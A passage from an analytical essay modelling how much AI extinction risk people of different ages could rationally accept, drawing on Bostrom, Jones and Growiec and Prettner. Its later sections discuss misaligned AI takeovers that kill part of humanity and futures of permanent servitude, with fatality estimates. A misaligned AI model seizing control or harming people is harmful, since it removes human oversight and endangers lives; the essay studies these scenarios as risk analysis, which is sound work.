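| Terminally ill patient | 90.4% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 90.7% |

The 20-year-old's threshold rises about fortyfold when impatience and a doubled quality of life both apply, although neither changes it much alone. Impatience reduces the prospective 1,400 years of life to the equivalent of 33, and since each counts double, they are worth about 65 present-day years. Waiting a year reduces that value by 3%, or roughly two years, and the ordinary year lived in the meantime makes up for only one. The net loss is about 1.5% of the value, fifteen times the 0.1% chance of dying, which was the 20-year-old's only reason to hurry before these preferences were included.

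If the new life is no better than the old one, a person loses nothing by waiting. The delay takes away 3% of 33 years of life, or about one year, which the year lived while waiting makes up for. If the new life is twice as good but the person is patient, delay postpones the good years without making them less valuable.

None of this matters much to the 85-year-old, whose 9% chance of dying within the year outweighs a 1.5% loss from postponement, and it matters even less to the patient.

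### When impatience becomes a reason to hurry

Discounting alone always favours a later launch, because it greatly reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch would bring but barely affects the next few years, which a catastrophe would take. Bostrom found that the effect reverses when life after the launch is sufficiently better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement.

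The launch rule shows how much better it must be. More impatience raises the threshold whenever

q1/q0 > 1 + (m − m1)/r.

At 10% yearly safety progress, impatience becomes a reason for haste for the 20-year-old if quality of life improves by more than 0.3%. Life would have to be about 23% better for the representative person, 85% better for the 85-year-old, and more than ten times as good for the patient. Doubling the quality of life is therefore enough for everyone in the table except the patient.

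In Bostrom's results for the representative person, starting from a 50% risk, a higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how much life improves after the launch. If life is no better, raising the rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 11.3 and then 12.5. If life is twice as good, the same increases shorten it from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7.

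However good life after the launch might be, the threshold cannot exceed (m + ρ)/(m + ρ + r), shown in the last column of the table. Above that level, the added safety from another year of work raises the expected value of life after the launch by more than impatience and the risk of dying first reduce it. Making that life 10,000 times better instead of ten times better would barely change anyone's decision.

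With both preferences, the 20-year-old still does best by waiting, but for much less time. The best wait falls from 23 years to about five if the risk starts at 20%, and from 28 years to about 14 if it starts at 50%.

### Diminishing returns to extra years

For a person who isn't impatient, the calculations so far treat 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40 years of the same quality. The essay *How much should we value life?* applies similar reasoning to driving. It estimates that the risk of dying in a car costs about $250 a year to someone who expects to live another 50 years, and about $25,000 a year to someone who expects another 10,000, for whom driving is probably not worth it. A person who finds this absurd may doubt that they will live 10,000 more years, but they may also value the later millennia less than the next few decades.

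Bostrom makes a similar point with a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining life on heads and kills them immediately on tails. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent between accepting and refusing the flip, but Bostrom thinks that few people would accept and that some would refuse even if heads also paid $10,000.

To represent this caution, Bostrom uses a power utility function, in which x years of life have the value

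u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

If γ is zero, every year counts equally, and the higher γ is, the faster the value of extra years falls. Bostrom's main figure is 0.26. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by 1.67 instead of 2, and a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one instead of 35. The person would accept a gamble between death and a doubled life only if the chance of death were below 40%.

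The now-or-never threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (L/V)^(1 − γ).

| Person | Every year counts equally | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.26, gain of only 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 95.8% | 90.4% | 19.4% |
| 85-year-old | 99.6% | 98.2% | 66.2% |
| Terminally ill patient | 99.9% | 99.5% | 89.5% |

The thresholds stay high, but the 20-year-old now needs a 9.6% chance of success instead of 4.2%. Across Bostrom's range for γ, from 0.15 to 0.35, their threshold runs from 93% down to 87%. (The formula treats an average of 1,400 years as if everyone lived exactly that long. Applying the curve to each possible lifespan separately lowers the 20-year-old's threshold by less than one point.)

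### Does a curve fitted to ten years hold for 1,400?

Bostrom's range for γ comes from health economics, where researchers ask people to trade length of life against health. For *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues interviewed two samples of the Spanish public. The 977 people in the first sample said how many healthy years would be just as good as ten years in various states of ill health. The researchers used these answers to predict how the 300 people in the second sample would choose between sequences of better and worse health.

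Counting every year equally gave significantly wrong predictions for 34 of the 41 health states. A power curve with an exponent of 0.65, Bostrom's high value of γ, reduced that number to 9. Earlier studies had found exponents from 0.74 to 1.03, where an exponent of 1 or more means no diminishing returns.

These answers concern ten years of life, and the sequences in the second survey differed only in their first year. Bostrom's model extends the curve to lives of 1,400 years. It uses a power curve, which never levels off, so even the thousandth year adds something. An exponential curve with the same curvature at ten years would level off, making 1,400 years of life worth scarcely more than 200.

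The choice between the two curves matters far more than the choice of γ. With the exponential curve, the now-or-never threshold is about 22% for the 20-year-old, instead of 90%, while it is 86% for the 85-year-old and 97% for the patient. These figures resemble those for an impatient person because an exponential curve is mathematically the same as constant discounting.

Over ten years, the evidence favours the power curve, because the exponential curve predicted the Spanish answers only slightly better than counting every year equally. But the power curve implies that people would give up the same proportion of their lives for better health, however long those lives are. Someone who would trade one year out of ten would also trade 140 out of 1,400. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence for this constant proportion as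 mixed even at ordinary lengths of life.

Caution about such gambles may not come from diminishing returns. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured both how people value length of life and how they treat probabilities. People valued gains in lifespan almost in proportion to their size, and their reluctance to gamble came from pessimism about their chances. If that is right, γ should be close to zero. A self-interested person might then want to correct for their pessimism, and the 20-year-old's threshold would return to nearly 96%.

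### Years left or the whole life?

Bostrom applies the utility function to the years a person has left, so an 85-year-old's next year is worth as much as the first year of life. One could equally apply it to the whole life, including the years already lived. An 85-year-old killed in a catastrophe would then be counted as having had 85 years of life rather than zero.

With γ at 0.26, this raises the threshold from 90.4% to 92.1% for a 20-year-old, from 98.2% to 99.3% for an 85-year-old, and from 99.5% to 99.9% for a terminally ill 40-year-old. People who have already had the most valuable years stand to lose less by risking the rest, and the effect is strongest for the old.

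The choice also explains some odd results in Bostrom's timing model, such as advice to wait three or four days before a launch with a 20% risk. A power curve is infinitely steep at zero, so if only the remaining years count, a few more days of life before a possible catastrophe are far more valuable than none. When the decades already lived count too, those days are worth little more than later ones, and the short wait is no longer optimal.

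### The three preferences together

Combining all three gives much more moderate now-or-never thresholds for the young than counting years alone.

| What the person takes into account | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years only | 96% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 3% impatience | 17% | 84% | 97% |
| Impatience, and life twice as good | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| Both of these and diminishing returns | 48% | 84% | 96% |

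The timing results change less. Bostrom adds the preferences one at a time for the representative person. With 10% yearly safety progress, the best waits are as follows.

| Preferences included | Best wait if the risk is 20% today | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% impatience | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Impatience, and life twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
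| Both of these and diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last row is close to the first because diminishing returns delay the launch about as much as better quality of life brings it forward. With a 50% starting risk, the optimal launch in the full model comes when the remaining risk is about 21%. An exponential curve gives similar waits (none and 7.4 years), but only because impatience has already reduced the potential gain to 65 years, too few for the two curves to differ much. Bostrom notes that the exponential version can justify much more caution when the discount rate is low and the improvement in quality is large.

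These waits are still based on the representative person's death rate of 2.5% a year, which is far too high for most people. Impatience and better quality of life together change the 20-year-old's best wait by more than a decade.

Measured diminishing returns may also include some impatience. The Spanish respondents chose between guaranteed outcomes, so Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues could not tell whether respondents valued later years less because those years were additional or because they came later. Bostrom takes γ from studies of this kind and applies it to years already discounted at 3%, which probably counts some of the impatience twice. Removing the double counting would put the 20-year-old's threshold between the 48% and 59% in the now-or-never table.

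### The "full cup" view

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life can be complete. They think it is bad to die before about seventy, but that living much longer adds little. This view is about how much the years are worth to the person who lives them, while the related idea of fair innings in bioethics is about whether people get their fair share of a normal lifespan.

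In the strictest form of diminishing returns, years after seventy are worth nothing. At 2024 death rates, about one 20-year-old in five dies before 70, and the average 20-year-old lives about 47 of the 50 years between 20 and 70. A successful launch would raise that to 49, so a 20-year-old's now-or-never threshold is only about 4%. If each year after seventy is worth 1% as much as an earlier one, the threshold is about 25%.

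A large improvement in quality of life greatly raises the risk a young person could accept. If life after the launch is twice as good, a 20-year-old could accept a 52% risk of extinction, even if years after age seventy count for nothing.

Under the strictest form, the 85-year-old has nothing to gain or lose, so they are indifferent to any risk. But many people who say they have had a full life would still like to live out the years they have left. If the 85-year-old fully values their remaining six years but sees no point in any beyond them, their threshold is zero, because they would gain nothing from a launch and could lose those six years. A 20-year-old with the same attitude could accept about 3%, because a launch would make them more likely to reach seventy. The younger person then has the higher threshold, which reverses the usual order.

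The reversal would disappear if the extra centuries were worth even as much in total as three months of ordinary life. The 85-year-old would then accept more risk than the 20-year-old again, because the older person has much less to lose. The view therefore increases caution more among the young than among the old. Bostrom agrees that the view would make the best launch dates significantly later.

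Bostrom rejects the view for a different reason. If people think life after seventy adds little because old age now brings illness, loneliness, pain and lost independence, that shows only that extra years under those conditions are worth little. A successful launch might restore youthful health, and friends and family could expect to live on too, so Bostrom sees no reason why extra years should be worth less merely because a person has already lived seventy.

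Even under present conditions, many old people value more time highly. For example, the hospital patients aged 80 or over were very reluctant to trade time for better health, and the survivors would give up even less time when researchers asked them again a year later.

This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to frailty. It is weaker against someone who thinks a life is complete once its main projects are finished, since good health would not change that. The hospital patients were also considering only one extra year, so their answers are evidence against the idea that years after seventy are worthless, but a poor guide to the value of the thousandth year.

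## What do economists' models of growth and mortality imply for different ages?

If AI only made people richer, the 20-year-old could accept up to about a 6% risk of extinction, the 85-year-old about 4% and the terminally ill patient about 1%. If it also halved everyone's death rate, the limits would be about 17%, 37% and 51%. These figures come from applying a model by the economist Charles Jones to the three people, and assume that extra income loses its value quickly as people get richer. If it loses value more slowly, the young could accept much more risk.

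### Trading growth for risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of the 2024 article, first imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.) The value of a year of life to someone who consumes c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ),

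or ū + log c if θ is 1. The constant ū sets how much better life is than death. The curvature θ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. (Jones calls it γ, the letter used above for diminishing returns to extra years.) If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

Jones chooses ū using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Jones applies that figure to a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times yearly consumption.

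Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate is higher than the annual risk times the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of annual consumption. At first that product is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is below the growth rate of 10%. The value of a year rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches ten times consumption. With θ at 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk is 33%. With θ at 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the risk were 2% a year, society should not start in either case.

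### Why even unlimited income buys little safety margin

With θ at 2, a year at today's average US consumption has a value of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and unlimited consumption raises it only to 7. A person who would otherwise stay at 6 should therefore accept at most a 14% risk (1 − 6/7) for unlimited wealth. This limit is the same at any age, as it is for any gain that improves the quality of life without lengthening it.

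Even unlimited wealth would therefore raise the quality ratio to only about 1.17. For life after a launch to be twice as good, most of the improvement would have to come from something other than money. If θ is 1, money alone could make life twice as good, but consumption would have to rise about 400-fold.

Poverty matters more here than age. For a person living on a quarter of average US consumption, a year of life is worth 3 instead of 6. They could accept an extinction risk of up to 57% in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones argues more generally that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take such gambles.

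### When AI also lowers death rates

Jones's second model has a single risk at launch, followed by faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a constant rate of 1% a year. With θ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the value of the future is

U = 7/(ρ + m) − 1/(ρ + m + g),

where g is the growth rate, m the death rate and ρ the discount rate, which Jones sets at 1% after an adjustment for births. The threshold is 1 − A/G again, with A the value of U without AI and G its value after a successful launch.

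| Curvature (θ) | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If θ is 2 or 3, a lower death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than unlimited income does. Jones explains that deaths avoided are "in the same units" as extinction risk, and illustrates this in slides from 2025: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Extra consumption, Jones notes, soon adds little utility.

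The 29% would be higher for someone who didn't discount the future. At a 1% discount rate, halving the death rate lowers ρ + m from 2% to 1.5%, which by itself justifies a 25% risk. At a discount rate of zero, halving the death rate would justify a 50% risk, and income growth would add about two percentage points.

Jones also lowers the discount rate in a version that counts future generations. If AI brings only unlimited income, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations live longer too. Part of that rise comes from population growth, since births stay the same while deaths fall. A self-interested person has no reason to count future generations in this way.

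### The three reference people

Halving the death rate adds 100 years of life in Jones's model, but between one and about seven and a half years for the three reference people.

The table below uses death rates that rise with age for the 20-year-old and the 85-year-old, no discounting, and Jones's other figures. It assumes the alternative to launching AI is never launching it.

| What success brings | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
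|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, θ = 1 | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% growth, θ = 2 | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Unlimited income at once, θ = 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| 10% growth and halved death rates, θ = 2 | 17% | 37% | 51% |
| 10% growth and 1,400 years of life, θ = 2 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

When growth is the only benefit, the young have a higher threshold than the old, the reverse of the usual order. Growth takes time to build up, and the patient will probably die before income has risen by 10%. With θ at 2, the gap between ages 20 and 85 is still small, because the benefit is never large and most of it comes in the first few decades.

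If the income arrived all at once, the order would reverse, and the 20-year-old would have the lowest threshold, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would make them much richer over a lifetime anyway.

Longer life restores the familiar pattern, and once success brings 1,400 years, income hardly affects the result.

Jones notes that it may be better to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and that the calculation applies from then on. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a forum post, adds a pause to the model as a third option. In its author's corrected code, pausing is sometimes best.

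### How fast does extra income lose its value?

The results for the young depend heavily on θ, which economists disagree about. The economist Danial Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the value of a statistical life rises with income more slowly than Jones's choice of θ = 2 implies. Studies find that when income rises by 1%, this value rises by 0.5% to 1%, which corresponds to a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8 in Jones's model.

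With θ at 0.5, age would matter a great deal even if AI did not improve health. The threshold for 10% growth alone would be about two-thirds for the 20-year-old, 7% for the 85-year-old and still about 1% for the patient.

When θ is below 1, the value of consumption has no upper limit, so instantly gaining unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a θ above 1. Lashkari's evidence has the advantage of being about actual trade-offs between money and the risk of death. But it covers only ordinary differences in income, whereas at 10% growth the 20-year-old would be nearly 400 times richer by age 79.

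### When a planner would rather have no AI

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much extinction risk an imaginary planner acting for humankind should accept, and their limits are much lower. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and θ is 1.5. The planner should launch AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. This limit falls to about 0.001% if θ is 2 and rises to 45% if θ is 1.

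Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because they value a year of life much more highly. They set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times higher, which makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. If a year were worth six in their main case, the limit on acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% limit therefore provides little information about AI, because it depends on valuing life far more highly than people appear to when they pay for safety.

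They also consider extinction that comes later. The planner in the main case should still launch if extinction were certain to happen at a known date at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never launch.

A launch that gave the self-interested 20-year-old a death rate of one in 1,400 a year would benefit them as long as extinction came more than about 60 years later. The planner needs a delay over three times as long because the planner also counts the people who would have lived afterwards.

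Growiec and Prettner grant that AI might protect humanity from other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and they treat this as equivalent to Jones's fall in the death rate. They doubt it matters much, because the risk of extinction from other causes is tiny compared with the risk from AI. That is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't apply to an 85-year-old, whose chance of dying from other causes is 9% a year.

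### How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build AI and asks what people alive today should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

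How much to spend also depends on whether the money works. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figures are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years of consumption, which give 1.8%.

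The full model starts with a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. These results give no weight to future generations.

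In a third of the runs, the best amount was zero because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The starting assumptions are not far from this result, since the best amount would fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective. But a 2% maximum risk is low compared with what many AI researchers expect. When Jones raised it to 10%, the average best amount rose to 20.7% of GDP.

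In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the United States should spend at least $310 billion a year on safety, and that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Lashkari questions whether safety spending and the speed of AI development are separate choices, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If so, reducing the risk would require more than money, because people would also have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

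### Accepting a risk and still paying to reduce it

Jones's two papers don't conflict, because they examine different choices. In one, people accept a 25% or 30% risk to halve their death rate. In the other, they give up much of their income to reduce a 1% risk by a fraction of a percentage point. Someone who would accept a 30% risk rather than go without AI would still much prefer a 10% risk.

The threshold depends on the ratio A/G because it compares a risky launch with no launch. If the launch will happen anyway, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1% of G. A larger G therefore raises both the risk a person would accept and the amount they would pay to reduce it.

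In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with θ at 1 would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction rather than forgo AI, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk. At 30% growth, consumption would return to its original level about seven years after such a cut, which makes the sacrifice less absurd than it sounds.

The value of safety also varies with age, depending on what AI delivers. The table shows how much life each person would lose, on average, from one percentage point of immediate extinction risk.

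| Life expectancy after success | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as without AI | 7 months | 3 weeks | 4 days |
| 1,400 years | 14 years | 14 years | 14 years |

If AI won't lengthen lives, spending on safety mainly benefits the young. The gap between ages is even larger when the danger is ten years away, as in Jones's 2025 model. One percentage point of risk would then shorten the 20-year-old's expected life by about six months, the 85-year-old's by about two days and the patient's by practically nothing. But if success brings 1,400 years of life, all three lose the same amount of expected life from a more dangerous launch. In that case, an old person who wants AI quickly has as strong a selfish reason as a young one to support spending on a safer launch.

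### Does the value of a statistical life fall with age?

Estimates of the value of a life based on wages and on car purchases tend to rise through early adulthood, peak in middle age and then fall. If every remaining year of life were worth $250,000, the value would instead fall steadily from about $15 million at 20 to $1.5 million at 85.

The figure measures what people will pay, and most 20-year-olds have little money, so the low values for young adults don't mean that they have less to lose.

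The evidence about old age is weaker. Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, notes that most of the research covers people of working age, and calls the discounts that analysts have applied to older people's lives arbitrary. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 surveys and found mixed results on whether older people would pay less to reduce their risk of dying. The size of the decline varied widely among the surveys that found one.

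Suppose an 85-year-old's remaining life is worth the same $10 million as a 40-year-old's. Each of the six remaining years is then worth about $1.7 million, or 42 times yearly consumption instead of six times. With θ at 2, even unlimited income would justify a risk of only about 2%, instead of 13%. The risk worth accepting for a longer life would barely change, because the value of a year appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Uncertainty about the value old people place on their lives therefore matters for arguments based on wealth and for decisions about safety spending, but hardly at all for arguments based on longevity.

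### Does fear of extinction make people more impatient?

The risk of one's own death and the risk that everyone dies are both reasons to care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the two. For a purely selfish person they are again interchangeable. If m is the yearly chance of dying from causes other than extinction and M is the yearly chance of extinction, a year of life one year from now has a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M).

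For people who care about their descendants, extinction is worse than dying of cancer because their children die too. In a population of constant size, someone who cares about later generations of their family as much as about themselves should discount the future only for M. Their own age and health then don't affect how much they discount it, so a terminally ill grandparent with these preferences would be as patient as a healthy 20-year-old. For people who care somewhat less about their descendants, age and health matter, but less than they do for people who care only about themselves.

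Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they care about the future and the less willing they are to invest in preventing it. The one exception they allow is that people may still support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk.

Among selfish people, the effect is strongest for the young. An extra 1% yearly chance of extinction multiplies the 20-year-old's total death rate by eleven, but raises the 85-year-old's only from 9% to 10%. If a successful launch would remove that danger, and safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, the highest risk they should accept today rises from 0.3% to about 9% for the 20-year-old and from 46% to 48% for the 85-year-old.

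## Which outcomes do the simple models leave out?

The calculations so far assume that a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone the benefits. Adding other outcomes can raise or lower the thresholds. If one failure in ten led to a future as bad as success would be good, nobody should accept a risk above 91%, however little time they had left. AI takeovers that left people alive would raise the thresholds. The possibility that ageing could be defeated without transformative AI lowers them mainly for the young, while cryonics lowers them mainly for the dying. Anyone who might not get the new medicine should also accept less risk than the earlier tables show.

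Here a failure means any launch that goes badly, whether or not it kills anyone.

### Outcomes worse than death

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected that it compares ordinary life, long life and death, but neglects futures in which many people end up in inescapable servitude. The commenter thought such futures were typical of near misses in alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. The commenter's main example was powerful people aligning the AI to themselves and using it to dominate everyone else for ever.

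Suppose that a share f of failures leads to a future like this, which is k times as bad as success is good, and that the other failures simply kill everyone. A launch is then worth (1 − p)V − p × f × k × V. Setting this equal to the L years of an ordinary life gives

p* = (1 − L/V)/(1 + fk).

| Failures worse than death | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient | Limit for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
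| None | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| One in ten, as bad as success is good | 87.1% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| One in ten, ten times as bad | 47.9% | 49.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One in ten, 100 times as bad | 8.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The last column is 1/(1 + fk), the threshold for someone with no time left. Being close to death no longer limits how much a person can lose, because someone with one year to live would lose only that year to an AI that kills everyone, but could suffer for centuries under one that keeps people alive. In the second row, the patient needs a 9.2% chance of success instead of 0.07%, about 128 times as high. The 20-year-old needs 12.9% instead of 4.2%, only about three times as high.

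This result assumes that the bad future lasts as long as the good one, which would require curing the patient even in the bad future. If servitude lasted only as long as people would have lived anyway, and each year of it was as bad as an ordinary year is good, the patient's threshold would hardly move and the 20-year-old's would fall only to 95.4%. A 2023 forum post on selfish risk-taking noted that people might also count on being able to end their lives, which would make such a future equivalent to an ordinary catastrophe. The commenter's scenario excludes that possibility because it is "inescapable".

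If safety work reduces both kinds of failure equally, the launch rule changes by the same factor. With fk at 1 and 10% yearly progress, the highest risk the 85-year-old should accept today falls from 46% to 23%. But if near misses cause the failures that are worse than death, safety work could make those failures more common. Suppose it cut the chance of failure from 50% to 40% but raised the share of failures worse than death from a tenth to a half. With k at 1, the value of a launch would fall from 45% to 40% of the value of a certain success.

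Another commenter replied that the economic reasons for servitude disappear once machines are better than humans at everything. The powerful could still mistreat people for pleasure, or kill the poor to use their atoms for something else. But history would be a poor guide, and much would depend on whether the powerful are sadistic or merely selfish enough to help only when it requires little sacrifice. The original commenter answered that the motive was the wish to feel socially dominant, as when kings made their subjects call them "Your Majesty", rather than economics or cruelty.

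Others in the thread disagreed about how bad things would get. One expected at least some of the powerful to be sadistic, and asked "How's veganism doing?" to point out how humans treat animals in their power. Another imagined a luxurious world where everyone has been brainwashed into being grateful to a god-emperor, and thought even that would be far better than a world of death and suffering.

If the god-emperor's world is the typical bad case, it should be counted as a success with a lower quality of life. The economic argument is a good reason to choose a small f, because it removes a familiar motive for forced labour. However, it doesn't affect k. A future 100 times as bad as success is good (k = 100) would halve every threshold even if only one failure in a hundred led to it (f = 0.01).

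One reader assumed that Bostrom had deliberately excluded such futures as "arcane", the paper's term for topics such as simulation theory and infinite ethics. Another objected that fates worse than death happen every day, and that medicine powerful enough to cure all disease would also make much worse fates possible.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

Some failures would be less bad than the models assume, because a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, might take control without killing everyone. Bostrom concludes that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence is higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, and "plausibly as high as 100%" under the go/no-go assumptions.

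Let d be the chance that a takeover kills a given person, and W the average number of years the survivors have left. Launching then beats never launching at any risk of takeover if

(1 − d)W ≥ L.

If a takeover killed half of humanity, survivors would need to live at least 118 more years on average to satisfy this condition for the 20-year-old, 12 for the 85-year-old and two for the patient. If it killed 90%, the figures would be 590, 60 and ten. The AI would therefore have to give survivors much better medicine than they have now, which seems unlikely after it had just killed billions of people.

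If a takeover killed half of humanity and the survivors lived out ordinary lives, the 20-year-old's threshold would rise from 95.8% to 97.8%, while the 85-year-old's and the patient's would barely change. If success added only 20 years, the thresholds would rise more, from 25% to 40% for the 20-year-old, from 77% to 87% for the 85-year-old and from 95% to 98% for the patient. The young benefit most because they have the most ordinary life left. But if the alternative is a safe launch in ten years, the 20-year-old's threshold stays at about 0.2%, so the chance of surviving a takeover gives the young no reason to hurry.

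The original formula can cover some of these cases unchanged if the catastrophe probability stands for the expected share of people killed, as Bostrom allows in a footnote. A 40% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity then counts as a 20% catastrophe probability.

This works only if the survivors get all the benefits of a success, because the formula gives 1,400 years to everyone the launch doesn't kill. It also treats the dead as a random sample. In a takeover that disrupted hospitals and power supplies, the 85-year-old and the patient would probably be among the first to die, so the average share killed would understate their risk.

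One reader thought the footnote undermined the whole argument. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance of extinction is equivalent to a deal that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% 1,400-year lives. The reader expected nearly everyone to find that deal reprehensible, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue. The deal would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some people care about even when everyone has the same chance beforehand.

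Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill differ. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal document from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that a large fraction of people would die but considers extinction unlikely. One forum commenter put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%, reasoning that an AI would gain perhaps a billionth more resources, or less, by killing humans. Another commenter's estimates implied that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

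Redwood Research's notes suggest that most people should act much the same whether they expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. For a self-interested person, the difference can determine whether to launch now or wait. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 30% would enter 7.5% into the formula if they expect 25% of people to die, and 27% if they expect 90% to die. With safety improving by 10% a year, a 70-year-old's limit is 14%, so they should want the launch now at 7.5% and should wait at 27%, assuming that survivors share the benefits.

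### Medical progress without transformative AI

The chance of defeating ageing without transformative AI lowers a person's threshold by an amount that depends on when the breakthrough might come. The breakthrough would have the same effect on their prospects as a perfectly safe launch on the same date. If it has a 50% chance of happening, the threshold is therefore halfway between the threshold for never launching and the threshold for a safe later launch. The table assumes that the treatment gives 1,400 years of life to everyone still alive when it arrives, and that the patient's disease is not cured before then.

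| Person | No breakthrough | 50% chance of one in 10 years | 50% chance of one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 95.8% | 48% | 49% |
| 50-year-old | 97.7% | 51% | 66% |
| 85-year-old | 99.6% | 88% | over 99% |
| Terminally ill patient | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The 20-year-old can wait, so it makes almost no difference to them whether the treatment comes in ten years or 30. Each additional percentage point of probability that it comes lowers the extinction risk they would accept by nearly a point.

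Once the treatment exists, thresholds change mainly for old people. An 85-year-old with the death rate of a 20-year-old would have no more reason to hurry than a 20-year-old. If only years of life count, and with 10% yearly safety progress, the 85-year-old's threshold for a launch today falls from 46% to zero. With 3% impatience and a doubled quality of life, it falls from 46% to 11%, while the 20-year-old's stays between 11% and 12%.

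Bostrom models this second case by assuming that everyone's death rate drops to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone deploys it. The table shows the best pause if AGI is available today, in the first of the paper's eight scenarios. The calculation includes impatience, better lives after the launch and diminishing returns.

| Risk when AGI arrives | Ordinary death rates, 3% impatience | Ageing defeated, 3% impatience | Ageing defeated, 1.5% impatience |
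|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom describes the pauses at 3% impatience as longer, "but not dramatically so". This is partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because impatience now matters far more than the death rate. Even if people stopped dying altogether, launching without an extremely long delay could still be best, provided that the launch improved life, people were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving.

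Healthy 20-year-olds already have this death rate, so the paper's special case roughly describes young people, at least until they begin to age.

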